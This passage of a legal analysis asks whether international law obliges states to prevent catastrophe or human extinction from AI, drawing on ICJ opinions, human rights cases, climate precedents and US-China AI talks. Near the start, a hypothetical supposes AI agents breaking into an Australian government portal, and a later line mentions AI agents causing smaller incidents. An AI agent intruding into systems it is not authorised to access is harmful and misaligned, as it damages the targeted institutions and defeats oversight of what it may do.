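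It is less clear whether the duty covers AI. The duty would clearly cover an engineered pathogen that spread abroad, but the commission's articles apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences, and governments disagree about how far states must prevent computer intrusions from their territory. The Albanian case rests on a broader principle, but it concerned mines that were already in the water, whereas an American official who has read the AI companies' warnings knows only that a disaster might happen.

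These rules apply more easily to smaller incidents. If the United States knew that OpenAI's agents were likely to break into another Australian government portal and did nothing, Australia would have a much stronger complaint than a state that feared human extinction.

### The right to life

Human rights treaties require states to protect life as well as refrain from killing. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said states must address reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody has died. Its interpretation is influential but not binding.

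The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty in a 2004 case about a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where a methane explosion had killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years before the explosion. The judges held that Turkey had violated the right to life, and that states must regulate dangerous activities before they kill anyone. A government that ignored a credible warning about a dangerous AI laboratory could face the same argument. But the danger in Istanbul was local and well understood, and the authorities could have vented the gas.

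Claimants have found it harder to use the right to life against a danger that threatens everyone. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the rights of Torres Strait Islanders to their homes and culture by doing too little to protect them from climate change. It found no violation of the right to life, partly because the islanders expected their islands to remain habitable for another 10 to 15 years, which left Australia time to act. A government could make the same argument about an AI catastrophe that researchers expect within a decade, although nobody knows whether there would be time to act once the danger was obvious.

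In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in a climate case brought by older women. It based the ruling on the right to private and family life and did not decide the claim under the right to life. The court allowed the women's association to sue but rejected the individual women's claims because it did not think climate change had affected them personally enough. Sancho and Wagner faced a similar obstacle when they sued over the Large Hadron Collider.

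In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the German law professor Silja Vöneky argues that human rights should be the standard for judging whether rules about such risks are legitimate. The right to life supports restrictions on dangerous research, but scientists also have a right to freedom of research, so a restriction needs a proper legal basis and must be proportionate. A government therefore could not justify every restriction by pointing to the number of lives at stake. Her argument is more useful for deciding how states may act than for showing that they have a duty to prevent extinction.

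### Precaution and future generations

Precaution in environmental treaties, such as the 1992 climate convention, affects how much care a state must take under its existing duties, but does not create a separate duty to prevent extinction. In 2011 an international tribunal held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is incomplete, and the International Court of Justice has since agreed.

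The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) argues that the commitment to future generations behind the Paris Agreement on climate change should extend to all existential risks. This is a good political argument, but the commitment is weaker in law. The ICJ describes people alive today as "trustees of humanity", but uses this idea only to interpret other rules. The Declaration on Future Generations, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, is not binding. None of this settles how much weight to give future people, which is the question behind the dispute over discount rates.

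### Nuclear weapons in 1996

The ICJ had an early chance to find a duty to protect humanity when the General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the court accepted that these weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". It held that using them would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but could not conclude definitively whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this holding, and the court's president decided it with his casting vote.

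The judges held that the right to life still applies in war but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings violate it, so the right did not settle the question.

This is strong evidence against a general rule that no state may endanger the human species. If the judges had recognised such a rule, they could have used it to answer the question at least for a nuclear war large enough to threaten everyone. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had asked them about extinction, and a single nuclear weapon used at sea would not cause it. They also did not say that a state may use nuclear weapons to save itself.

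A government might use the same reasoning to argue that it must build a dangerous AI system before a rival does because its own survival is at stake. The 1996 opinion provides little support for this argument, because the exception the judges left open concerned self-defence in an extreme emergency, which is very different from peacetime competition.

The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. They relied mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states had already promised to negotiate. No treaty contains a comparable promise about superintelligence.

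### Climate change in 2025

The court's advisory opinion on climate change, delivered on 23 July 2025, was unanimous. The American Society of International Law counts it as the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's nearly 80-year history.

According to the text published by the United Nations, the required level of care rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, both of which states assess using scientific evidence. Where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable, the standard is more demanding for every state, and new knowledge can raise it further. The judges found the risk to the climate "indisputably established" and therefore called the standard "stringent".

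The judges relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the participating governments agreed that its reports were the best available science. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that the judges also met privately with the panel's chair and eight other climate scientists in November 2024. They did not have to choose between rival experts, whereas an American judge in a trial about AI would.

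The judges called climate change an "existential threat". A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* also quotes them calling it "an existential problem of planetary proportions". They did not find that it would cause human extinction, and the word "existential" had no legal effect. The duty applies to any risk of significant harm, which is a far lower threshold than extinction.

### From the climate to AI

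The stringent standard is the part of the climate opinion that is hardest to apply to extinction by AI.

| | Climate change | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger established? | Yes, and no participant seriously disputed the science | Experts disagree about whether it is even plausible |
| Has harm of this kind begun? | Yes | No, though AI agents have caused smaller incidents |
| Is there an agreed measure of success? | Keeping warming to 1.5°C | None |
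| Do treaties say what states must do? | Yes, in some detail | No |

Because the duty includes precaution, scientific disagreement does not remove it altogether. The judges also held that states must actively seek the information they need to assess a risk. This requirement suits AI well. If it applies, a government with frontier developers on its territory could not claim to be unaware of a danger if it had never asked to see their test results.

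Two other parts of the opinion might carry over. A state can have a duty even if the harm would come from the combined activities of many countries and nobody can say how much each contributed, so a government could not excuse itself by pointing to its rivals. States with more resources are expected to do more, which would put the greatest burden on the United States and China.

All this supports a duty to investigate AI, supervise developers and warn other states about serious incidents. It doesn't support a duty to ban superintelligence, because a state could reasonably say it had weighed conflicting evidence and chosen a less drastic measure. Even the more limited duty depends on treating an AI catastrophe like environmental harm, which no international court has yet done.

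### The UN panel and the talks between Washington and Beijing

An article on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, credits the IPCC with helping to bring about the climate treaties and suggests a new international body for emerging technologies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research each year without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested groups, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

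If the panel eventually found broad agreement about a danger, a state that did not act on the finding would have a harder time claiming that it had taken enough care. A report of deep disagreement would make that claim easier. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. They need not apply the treaty to national defence, and it does not oblige them to prevent human extinction.

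The United States and China have dealt with military AI directly. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two countries had still not settled the details of their planned channel for urgent alerts about AI incidents (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*).

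After that meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation", which would cover much less. In the Chinese state news agency's more general account, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

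These talks may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but they do little to establish a legal duty. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires them to. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

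### What use is a duty that nobody can enforce?

*The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (Simmons & Simmons, 2025) points out that an advisory opinion is not binding. The ICJ can make binding decisions only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. Both can also veto action by the UN Security Council.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe their climate duties to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no special injury can complain of a violation. This would solve part of the standing problem for a danger to everyone, but the complaining state would still need a court able to hear the case.

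In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test had landed, sued nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice to enforce the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could go ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

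Defenders of international law reply that national courts often enforce its duties. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse-gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because of the pandemic. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, the law firm Hausfeld expects the 2025 opinion to strengthen climate lawsuits, though the firm has an interest in bringing them.

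The Dutch judges had a number to enforce because the IPCC had published a range of emission cuts for developed countries, with 25% at the lower end. A judge asked to protect the public from AI would have no such figure, but could still order a government to carry out a risk assessment it had neglected.

Legal duties can also influence later treaties. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons repeats the duty to negotiate disarmament in much the same words as the 1996 opinion. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so it does not yet bind the governments that hold these weapons.

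AI presents the same difficulty, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that even a binding ICJ judgment against the United States was not automatically enforceable in American courts. A claim is more likely to succeed in Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and British judges apply the European human rights convention. Those judges could require the British government to take more care, but they have no authority over the American or Chinese governments.
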